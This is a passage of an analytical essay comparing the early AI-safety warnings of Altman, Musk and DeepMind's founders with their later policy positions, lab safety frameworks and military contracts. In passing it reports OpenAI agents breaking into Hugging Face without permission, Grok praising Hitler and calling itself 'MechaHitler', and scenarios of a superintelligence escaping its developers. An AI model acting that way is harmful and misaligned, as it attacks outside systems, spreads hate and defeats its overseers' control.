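OpenAI came closer to Altman's 2015 proposals on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make such arguments rigorous for AI. The paper describes good practice for developers, not a law that would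 let an official stop a training run.

### Public money for safety research

OpenAI's blueprint is more modest than Altman's 2015 request for safety funding, let alone the $100 billion he mentioned on stage that June. It recommends that Congress fund CAISI and let it give grants to universities and other organisations that develop ways to test and audit AI, but does not name a sum. It also recommends investing in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

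Testing is a useful part of safety research, but it mostly shows whether a model is dangerous, not how to make it safe. OpenAI no longer stresses public money for making models safe, which is understandable because AI companies now have large budgets. Independent public funding is still more valuable than OpenAI suggests in its proposals, because researchers paid by a company also depend on it for access and permission to publish.

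### America's lead

In 2015 Altman thought regulation would not make the United States lose its lead in AI because American companies had a head start. By September 2026 OpenAI had a different reason for thinking so. Lehane wrote that being ahead technically "will matter little" if people do not trust AI enough to use it, and that strong safeguards would help the United States keep its lead.

This argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, which are slow to adopt products they don't trust. It is weaker for a military rival, which may care more about a model's power than its safety record. For that case, the blueprint separately proposes stricter export controls on advanced chips. If other countries can't get enough chips to catch up, American companies can spend longer on testing without losing their lead.

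OpenAI doesn't have the same confidence in state laws. In July, Lehane (2026) warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies and divert money from safety. He may be right about 50 conflicting laws, but he also praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws, so state laws don't have to conflict.

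### Casey Newton's charge and OpenAI's answers

Newton published his column in April 2026, a few days after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman had responded by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI and to settle their disagreements through democracy. Newton condemned the violence but pointed out that Altman had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to human existence. He wrote that when legislatures have tried to regulate AI, OpenAI "has fought them at every turn", citing the EU AI Act, SB 1047, the SB 53 subpoena and the Illinois liability bill.

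Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, but each of his examples is accurate. "At every turn" is an exaggeration, because OpenAI had endorsed the federal bill on the AI Safety Institute. Between 2023 and 2025, his description is accurate for the laws that would have imposed binding safety duties on OpenAI. It is less accurate after June 2026, when OpenAI began asking for some of those duties.

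OpenAI's main answer is that the national government should regulate frontier safety. Lehane argues that state officials lack access to classified information and the experts needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. This is a good reason to prefer a federal law, but it only weakly supports opposing SB 1047, because Congress had no equivalent law ready. OpenAI moved towards the critics' position in 2026. In July Lehane wrote that states should not carry out highly technical reviews. Eight weeks later he still preferred federal assessments but endorsed a California bill to approve independent assessors, saying states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts.

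OpenAI also says that strict rules should apply only to a few rich laboratories, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. It has been fairly consistent about this since 2023, and the idea has support in Congress. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) bases its coverage on how much a developer spends on AI, including security and evaluation as well as training. But concern for small developers cannot explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which already exempted developers whose models cost less than $100 million to train.

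Lehane attributes the newer endorsements to AI becoming much more capable. Wanting stricter rules for more dangerous systems is reasonable, and Altman had planned for this in 2015 with his checkpoint. But he also wanted work on the safeguards to begin immediately, because it would take so long. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills only after the legislature had passed them, too late to win any votes there. Its support could still influence Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI opposed it.

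## How does Musk's later conduct compare with his early warnings?

From 2017 to 2024, Musk called for AI regulation more firmly than he had at MIT, and he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed. But by 2026, outside reviewers rated the safety practices of xAI, which he founded in 2023, well below those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Asking for regulation, 2017 to 2024

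In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He wanted governments to act before something went wrong, because he thought it would be too late afterwards. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would want rules before officials knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a new agency should first learn what AI developers were doing, and write rules only once it understood. This was close to Altman's 2015 proposal that governments observe progress.

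Musk continued to call for AI regulation after founding xAI. In September 2023, two months after the company's public launch, he said after a private meeting with senators that AI needed a referee. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, though he called it "a tough call". Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed opposing it, but the bill could also have subjected xAI to audits.

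Musk defended this record badly at the 2026 trial, where OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation. Musk didn't know off the top of his head, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, although he had posted about SB 1047 less than two years earlier. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Musk had told the same story on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018, so he did not invent it for the trial, but it still rests on his word.

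### His months in the Trump administration

Musk had more access to power in early 2025 than ever before. He had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump, and he led the administration's cost-cutting effort until the end of May. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Musk had told the governors they needed this kind of insight.

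Trump had promised to revoke the order before Musk endorsed him, so it would be unfair to blame Musk for the decision. Musk had worked at PayPal with David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI, but that does not show that Musk shaped the administration's AI policies. A fairer criticism is that Musk is not known to have used his position to ask for the oversight he had wanted for years, though he may have done so in private.

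### The Colorado suit

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law would require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from such discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). It covers systems used to decide things such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job, the Justice Department (2026) said when it joined the case on xAI's side.

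Opposing this law doesn't contradict Musk's early warnings. Those were about machines escaping human control, which is a different danger from the real harm done by a program that unfairly rejects job applicants. Someone can also want inspectors in AI labs and think that Colorado wrote a bad law. xAI complained that it would have to "embed the state's preferred views" in its systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The company had made a similar distinction in Europe in 2025, when it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI companies but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

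xAI's legal reasoning is harder to reconcile with the warnings. It argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the constitutional right to free speech. If judges accepted that broadly, companies could use it against safety laws too, because a rule that a chatbot must refuse to help with bioweapons also controls what the chatbot says. A government would have a much better reason for that rule and might well win, but it would have to fight the case first.

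An earlier xAI suit also fits poorly with Musk's statement to the governors that understanding AI development should come first. In December 2025 xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and by spring 2026 the case was before an appeals court, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The suit and the statement are not completely opposed, because public disclosure reveals more to competitors than a confidential report to an agency would.

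The Colorado case stopped before any ruling on free speech. On 28 April HR Dive (2026) reported that a magistrate judge had suspended enforcement at both sides' request. xAI would have 28 days to renew its challenge after Colorado adopted detailed rules or a new law.

### Founding xAI during the call for a pause

Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI, probably after he had incorporated xAI. The company's Nevada filing is dated 9 March and the letter 22 March, although Lopatto and Robertson write that he signed shortly before incorporating the company.

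Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed his plans. Musk answered that the pause letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. He did not break the terms of the pause, because xAI had no model near the level of GPT-4 that year. But that also meant the pause would not have held him back and would have given him six months to catch up. Readers of the letter would have wanted to know that its most famous signatory was starting a competing AI company.

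xAI began as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public good as well as profit. It had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

### xAI's safety policies

xAI (2025) published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In between, xAI released Grok 4, its best model at the time, without a safety report, which Fortune (2025) covered that July.

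| Version | What it added or left out |
|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Covered only future models that xAI had not begun to develop |
| August 2025 | Allowed release if a model was dishonest less than half the time on one test |
| December 2025 | Adapted the policy to California's SB 53, which took effect the next day |
| June 2026 | Covered four kinds of risk, but set no number for loss of control |

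The August rule was very weak. Its test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure will say things it does not believe, and a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even a strict limit would not have been enough, because an honest model could still be dangerous.

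The June 2026 policy is better. xAI (2026) promises to release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, and describes tests for deception and trials of AI agents in closed environments. But xAI itself decides which risks are acceptable. It also calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative", including one in which a superintelligent system escapes its developers. Musk warned of such an escape in his 2014 Edge comment.

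xAI has a reasonable argument for concentrating on something more concrete. An AI would need skills such as hacking to escape, and xAI already tests for those. However, three weeks after the policy took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That was not a superintelligence wreaking havoc, but AI systems attacking outside computers without permission had stopped being speculation.

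### Outside assessments and Grok's record

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave xAI an F. Seven independent reviewers scored nine companies.

| Company | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they called its risk limits "effectively non-binding" because nothing connected a breach to a decision about release. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the newer policy, which answers part of this complaint. xAI also did not reply to the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the reviewers may have missed work that it keeps private. Six of the nine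 companies failed on existential safety, and nobody did well.

The grade is unlikely to reflect hostility towards Musk. He gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its pause letter. One of the reviewers runs Encode, the non-profit that filed a brief in his case against OpenAI.

The index also criticises xAI over reports that people used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX on 1 December 2026 over such images of real children in New Mexico, alleging that the defendants had ignored warnings from staff. No court has ruled on the claims. These harms are very different from extinction, but preventing them is easier than controlling a superhuman machine.

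Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was not prioritizing safety, and that he feared Grok could help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026)). These, too, are one side's claims in a lawsuit.

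xAI has also sought military customers and committed itself to serving them "without ideological constraints", the Future of Life Institute reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned its safety record in a letter to the defence secretary about its Pentagon contract, as described by Field, in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. Musk endorsed a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in 2015. Selling a chatbot to the Pentagon doesn't break with that, but a company that still wanted the ban would have at least one constraint to mention.

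### What Musk said under oath

Musk testified in April 2026 that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, Axios reported. He then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Savitt asked whether for-profit status was a safety risk, and Musk said it "creates some safety risk". When Savitt asked if xAI had that risk, Musk answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

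Musk had not always seen profit that way. In a 2016 email to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he wrote that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been "the wrong move" because the "sense of urgency is not as high". He was worried about falling behind DeepMind. In court he said he had only been speculating.

The jury learned little about what xAI does to make its models safe. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. Lopatto and Robertson describe a narrower ruling, in which the judge allowed limited questions about profit and safety but excluded the safety details of particular products. Musk also avoided elaborating on xAI because SpaceX had recently bought it and was in the quiet period before a share sale, when regulators restrict what a company can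 say.

Much of the coverage mocked Musk for asking "Why would it be a card?" when Savitt mentioned OpenAI's "safety card". These safety reports are usually called system cards, and xAI calls its own reports model cards, so his confusion proves less than it seemed to. In an earlier deposition, he had claimed that xAI prioritized safety more than OpenAI did, according to TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*. The institute's reviewers concluded the opposite.

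### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

xAI no longer exists as a separate company. By October 2026 it was calling itself SpaceXSI, and its legal name was SpaceXAI LLC, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceX also paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes AI coding software. It released Grok 4.7 in September with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, called safety upgrades. Musk's AI work is now tied to a much larger business, which by his own account of the profit motive should make it riskier.

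### A safer competitor, or another man with holy water?

Musk defends xAI by arguing that powerful AI is coming whatever he does, so it is better for someone who cares about safety to build it than to leave it to others. Altman had made much the same case to him in May 2015. Musk added his own argument in April 2023, when he told Fox News that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it. xAI still gives understanding the universe as its mission.

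An obvious weakness of the theory is that, by Bostrom's argument, a curious machine would seek energy and computers as much as any other machine. It might also find people interesting without leaving them free or keeping many of them alive.

The broader defence is reasonable in principle, but it works only if xAI is safer than its competitors and strong enough to influence the outcome. According to the 2026 index, xAI is not safer. Musk cast doubt on its influence when he testified that xAI was the smallest of the main AI developers and probably would not be the first to reach AGI. If neither condition holds, xAI mostly adds to the pressure on other labs to move faster.

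In August, Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. This account comes from *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), an openly hostile retelling of a report in The Information, so Musk's exact words and any qualifications are missing. Landymore objected that if nobody can control such an AI, it makes no difference who builds it first.

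In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and ridiculed the man with the pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control it. If the report is accurate, Musk no longer expects to control AI himself, but he proposes to build it anyway, before somebody else does.

One answer to Landymore is that whoever builds the first uncontrollable AI might choose its values while that is still possible, and a machine with good values might not need controlling. To rely on this answer, Musk would have to be confident that the values he chose would last in a machine nobody could correct, a confidence he had laughed at. Grok's behavior gives him little reason for it. In July 2025, while xAI was aiming for an AI that seeks the truth, Grok publicly praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

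## How does the later conduct of DeepMind's founders compare with what they said?

Neither of the safeguards that DeepMind's founders described after selling to Google has lasted. The ethics board seems to have met once, and in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Hassabis tried and failed to win DeepMind more independence, but he also co-wrote the 2025 post in which Google dropped its ban on AI weapons. In 2015 he thought it was much too early for regulation, but in 2026 he asked for a body that could keep dangerous models off the American market.

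### What happened to the ethics board

In early 2016 Hassabis said Google would probably name the board's members "shortly". Google had not named them by December, when Nature World News (2016) reported that Suleyman thought the risks the board was meant for were still decades away. When asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, Suleyman said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page the same question.

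Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, later wrote that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and was then effectively abandoned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. Kirsch seems to be summarising earlier reporting rather than describing something he saw. If he is right, the board was already defunct when Hassabis promised to reveal its members.

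The board may have been very powerful on paper. 9to5Google, summarising an investigation by the magazine 1843, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. All three founders were rumoured to be members. The account of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the sale, and it is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's 2016 description of the board as mainly educational. But if the board's main power began only with AGI, it would have had little to do in 2016, which might explain why nobody hurried to revive it.

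DeepMind and Google set up several other bodies, none of which had that kind of power. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a unit to study the social effects of AI, but a research unit cannot stop a project. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that technologists must take responsibility for the impact of their work. In 2019 Google closed a London panel that reviewed its health care AI, after disagreements about the panel's effectiveness, according to Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*. That spring Google also scrapped an eight-member external council on AI about a week after creating it, because of a row over one member's social views, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

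Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The committee's role shows that DeepMind continued to review its own work, but an internal committee is not independent of the company.

### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's managers also tried to change who controlled the company. Their proposals included a partial spin-out from Google and the kind of legal structure non-profit groups use. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) takes this account from The Wall Street Journal and adds that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work from then on. Google executives would make up most of that board, although the founders had wanted a check on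 Google in 2014.

Hassabis concluded that he should stop negotiating over governance structures and focus on building trust with Google's leaders. Kirsch quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." Sebastian Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis for his biography, *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis's thinking is therefore much better documented than Google's reasons for refusing.

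Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who resigned in 2026, attacked this philosophy in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He quotes Hassabis's objection that such a board would probably fail to "do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Google's external council collapsed in a week, which gives that objection some support. Turner accepts the objection but replies that a trusted executive faces the same crunch while holding shares in the company, with friends among its managers and no duty to explain himself in public.

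### A condition of the sale, a policy and a pledge

In 2015 Hassabis said that DeepMind had ruled out military and intelligence uses. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) reported that Hassabis had obtained a promise to this effect from Google when he sold the company. Perrigo told him that the promise was in a signed contract, and Hassabis did not dispute this in his published answer.

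The contract is not public, so it is unclear how long the condition was supposed to last or whether it covered more than DeepMind's own technology. Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI labs in 2023, and lawyers could disagree about whether the condition covers the merged lab's models. DeepMind would also have to enforce the condition against Google, which owns it.

Google's 2018 AI principles were a company policy that followed staff protests over Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. According to TechSpot, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the project and at least 13 resigned. Google let the contract lapse. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported the new principles that June.

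Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The policy covered all of Google, but it allowed military work that DeepMind had said it would refuse, and Google could change it without anyone else's approval.

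In 2018, all three DeepMind founders signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in, or support, developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind also signed as an organisation. Hassabis had asked governments to ban such weapons in the July 2015 letter, and the pledge added a commitment about his own conduct.

| Safeguard | Kind of promise | Who could change it | What happened |
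|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board, 2014 | Condition of the sale | Google and DeepMind, on terms that are not public | Apparently one meeting |
| No military use, 2014 | Reported condition of the sale | Google and DeepMind, on terms that are not public | Google sells AI to armed forces, including the American and Israeli ones |
| AI principles, 2018 | Company policy | Google alone | Google removed the weapons and surveillance bans in 2025 |
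| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Public pledge by individuals and companies | Each signatory | Hassabis still opposes such weapons, but Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models |

### Hassabis's reasons for dropping the ban

Google removed the two bans on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The post cites a global competition for AI leadership and argues that democracies should lead AI development. In place of the bans, Google promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks".

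Hassabis gave two reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said democratic values were under threat, so Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, for example in defending against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also said capable models were now available from many companies, some of them free to download. He added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them anyway.

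The world did become more dangerous between 2018 and 2025, and Hassabis is entitled to change his mind about working with armies. But he denied having done so. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he told Perrigo, and said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. He is right that the 2018 principles included this test, both among Google's objectives and in a list of applications it would not pursue. But the same list also banned weapons regardless of the benefits, and Google has since deleted that ban while keeping the test.

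His point about availability is also weaker than it looks. It applies only to commodity models, which the Pentagon can get elsewhere, so Google's refusal to supply them does the country little harm. It doesn't apply to Google's best models if they are much better than the free ones.

### The Pentagon contract

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to Turner. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms. Google followed in late April, in a deal first reported by The Information. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* cites Reuters as saying such contracts were worth up to $200 million each.

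Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought the terms looked weaker than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract and may have weakened its assurances elsewhere.

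Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before it was confirmed, and the total later reached about 1,000. That was far fewer than in 2018, and this time Google did not back down. One former employee, who had resigned over Project Maven, told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. Several employees said publicly they had resigned over the contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

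Turner had tried to give Google an alternative. His 25-page proposal included contract language that would have allowed uses such as missile defence but not targeting without human control. A review body would have advised on contracts, and any decision to override its advice would have appeared in a yearly report to Google's AI staff. He sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it, and Turner says they never did. This is only one side's account, and it suggests that Hassabis didn't push the idea, not that he blocked it.

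Nothing public shows what Hassabis said to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the contract. TechSpot reported that Hassabis told staff he was comfortable with Google's position because it made sense to support democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An AI company might reasonably do such work for an army, but that is a poor defence of this contract, which isn't limited to those areas.

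Turner argues that Hassabis and Legg can't keep the 2018 pledge while building AI for a customer that wants autonomous weapons. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a device such as a drone. Supplying a general tool is also not the same as helping to build a weapon, and Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. So there is no proof that either founder has broken the pledge. But Google gave up its veto over lawful uses, and Hassabis and Legg would probably never find out if its models were used in an autonomous weapon on classified networks.

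### Hassabis on AGI, racing and rules

In November 2015 Hassabis said human-level AI was "many decades away". By April 2025 he was telling Perrigo that it might be five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He still held AGI to the same standard, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and had complained to Perrigo that others were watering the definition down.

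Hassabis's 2015 reassurance depended on having decades to prepare, and he has since admitted that preparation is behind schedule. In February 2025 he warned in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules would have to be international. In his 2026 essay he called the race "extremely intense" and wrote that the field was not giving itself enough time to get the next step right. He ran the AI lab of Google, one of the main competitors in that race.

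He now wants the United States to set up a standards body, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from.
2. At first, developers voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release.
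3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, models have to pass them before release in the American market.
5. If the danger grows, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog running within months. He had already briefed the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials.

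This broadly fits his 2015 position, because he had expected a decade of research to suggest what to regulate, and eleven years later he had a list of things to test. His plan is also stronger in one respect than OpenAI's June blueprint, which would never let government testers block a release.

Critics found Hassabis's proposal too weak for the danger he described. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. That is a little unfair, since a model that failed a compulsory test could not be sold in the United States. It is harder to answer Eli Tyre, who asked whether a company could escape the tests by never releasing a model and using it internally to build stronger ones. The proposal would also start with a voluntary stage, and by Hassabis's own forecast there may not be much time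 after it.

Soares was also annoyed that Hassabis wrote only that "experts disagree", without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 per cent or at least 50 per cent. Legg gave the same two figures in 2011 for the risk of extinction from badly made AI. Hassabis's framework mentions keeping control of self-improving systems but, like the founders' 2015 essay for Edge, never mentions extinction.

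### Legg's forecast, fifteen years later

In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. His median date has hardly moved, while most people in the field have brought theirs forward.

However, he is much more confident than he was in 2011. A log-normal curve fitted to his 2011 dates gives a probability of about 45 per cent that AGI arrives before late 2026, and about 4 per cent that it arrives in the 13 months after that. Since AGI had not arrived, the 2011 forecast would now imply a chance of 4 of the remaining 55 points, or about 7 per cent, by the end of 2027. "Minimal AGI" may be an easier target than what he was asked about in 2011, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 7 and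 65 per cent.

The forecast also makes the Edge essay look worse. Legg and his co-founders wrote there in 2015 that human-level AI would take a generation of researchers. If Legg's forecast is right, it will have taken about 13 years.

### Suleyman and containment

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in September 2023, the same month he dismissed the existential threat as a distraction. In the book he argues that societies must find a way to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down AI and synthetic biology, although he says history suggests they will fail. His proposals include far more safety research, outside audits, and using the concentrated supply of advanced chips to gain time.

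The book and the remark are less contradictory than they sound. Suleyman was mainly worried about what people would do with cheap and powerful technology, such as releasing an engineered virus, and he thought talk of a machine turning on humanity distracted from that. He had made nearly the same complaint in 2015. Even so, believing that a technology could cause catastrophes on that scale is very different from comparing it to a washing machine.

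By December 2025, Suleyman also took the danger of runaway AI seriously enough to promise that Microsoft would stop work on any such system. The promise is clear but hard to check, because Microsoft would decide which systems qualify.

Suleyman had left Google before it dropped the weapons ban, so he isn't responsible for that decision. Microsoft, where he runs the consumer AI business, has agreed to Pentagon terms like Google's, according to Nolan. Turner notes that Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which Google did not. No public evidence shows that Suleyman took part in either Microsoft decision.

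### Google's lobbying

Google has asked governments for different policies than Hassabis has. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan, it asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, much as OpenAI did that month. Later that year it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code and the AI Act could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

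These were company positions, and they do not show what Hassabis thought. His 2026 framework does not mention state laws. He signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind but published it on his own blog, and it does not commit Google to support a bill.

### Did circumstances change, or did the promises become expensive?

The case for Hassabis is that he made these promises when DeepMind's best-known system played Atari games, and he could not have foreseen a conflict over AI between great powers or a Pentagon that would punish a company for saying no. Anthropic's treatment shows that by 2026 refusal could seriously harm a company. Google had even more to lose because it had so many government contracts.

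The dates count against this defence. Google dropped its weapons ban in February 2025, about 11 months before the Pentagon's ultimatum to its contractors, so the ultimatum can't explain that decision. Changed circumstances could also have justified a narrower exception for cyberdefence or biosecurity, the work Hassabis keeps citing, but Google removed the whole ban.

The charge that safeguards were abandoned when they became burdensome is therefore mostly right about Google but only partly right about the founders. They spent years trying to get a structure that Google could not overrule, and Google refused. Hassabis is responsible, however, for later putting his name to the new principles and saying that nothing had changed.

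Hassabis relied on being trusted and being present when decisions were made, rather than on formal safeguards. In August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. He told staff he wanted time to help make sure that AGI "goes well for humanity". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over and reports to Pichai, wrote in a memo that the lab must operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

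## Were the warnings sincere, or were they a way to gain position?

Legg and Musk almost certainly believed their warnings, because they had little to gain from them at the time. Altman probably believed his too, but the evidence is weaker, because his surviving private messages from 2015 went to Musk, whose money and fame he wanted. Hassabis and Suleyman said so little about extinction in those years that the question is whether they played down the risk, rather than whether they exaggerated it.

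### Belief, positioning and a mixture

The simplest reading is that the founders believed their warnings. A second is that they would have given the same warnings without believing them, because the warnings helped them recruit researchers, raise money, win public trust or shape the rules. A third combines the two, with the founders coming to believe what suited them. An ambitious person who hears that AI may be the most powerful technology in history has a motive to believe it and to conclude that they are the right person to build it, and may never notice how much that motive helped to convince them.

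A warning can be both useful and sincere. A locksmith who once lost everything to a burglar may warn his customers in complete earnest and still sell more locks. So it isn't enough to show that Altman's warnings helped OpenAI. Evidence counts only if one reading makes it more likely than another does:

odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he believed it ÷ chance if he was only positioning himself)

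Suppose a reader starts by giving even odds that a founder's warnings were sincere. A public essay about extinction would not change those odds, because a clever impostor is about as likely to write one as a believer. A bitter private argument with an old friend might be ten times as likely from a believer, which would raise the probability of sincerity to about 91 per cent.

Later conduct is weaker evidence of sincerity because people change their minds. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. As an illustration, assume the chance of this was 40 per cent if Altman still feared AI and 80 per cent if he did not, and that the starting probability that he was sincere in 2015 is 50 per cent. If his views could not have changed since 2015, OpenAI's opposition would lower that probability to 33 per cent. If a sincere believer had a 50 per cent chance of losing his fear by 2024, the probability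 would fall only to 43 per cent. These figures are invented, but any real chance of a change of mind weakens the inference in the same way.

### Legg and Musk

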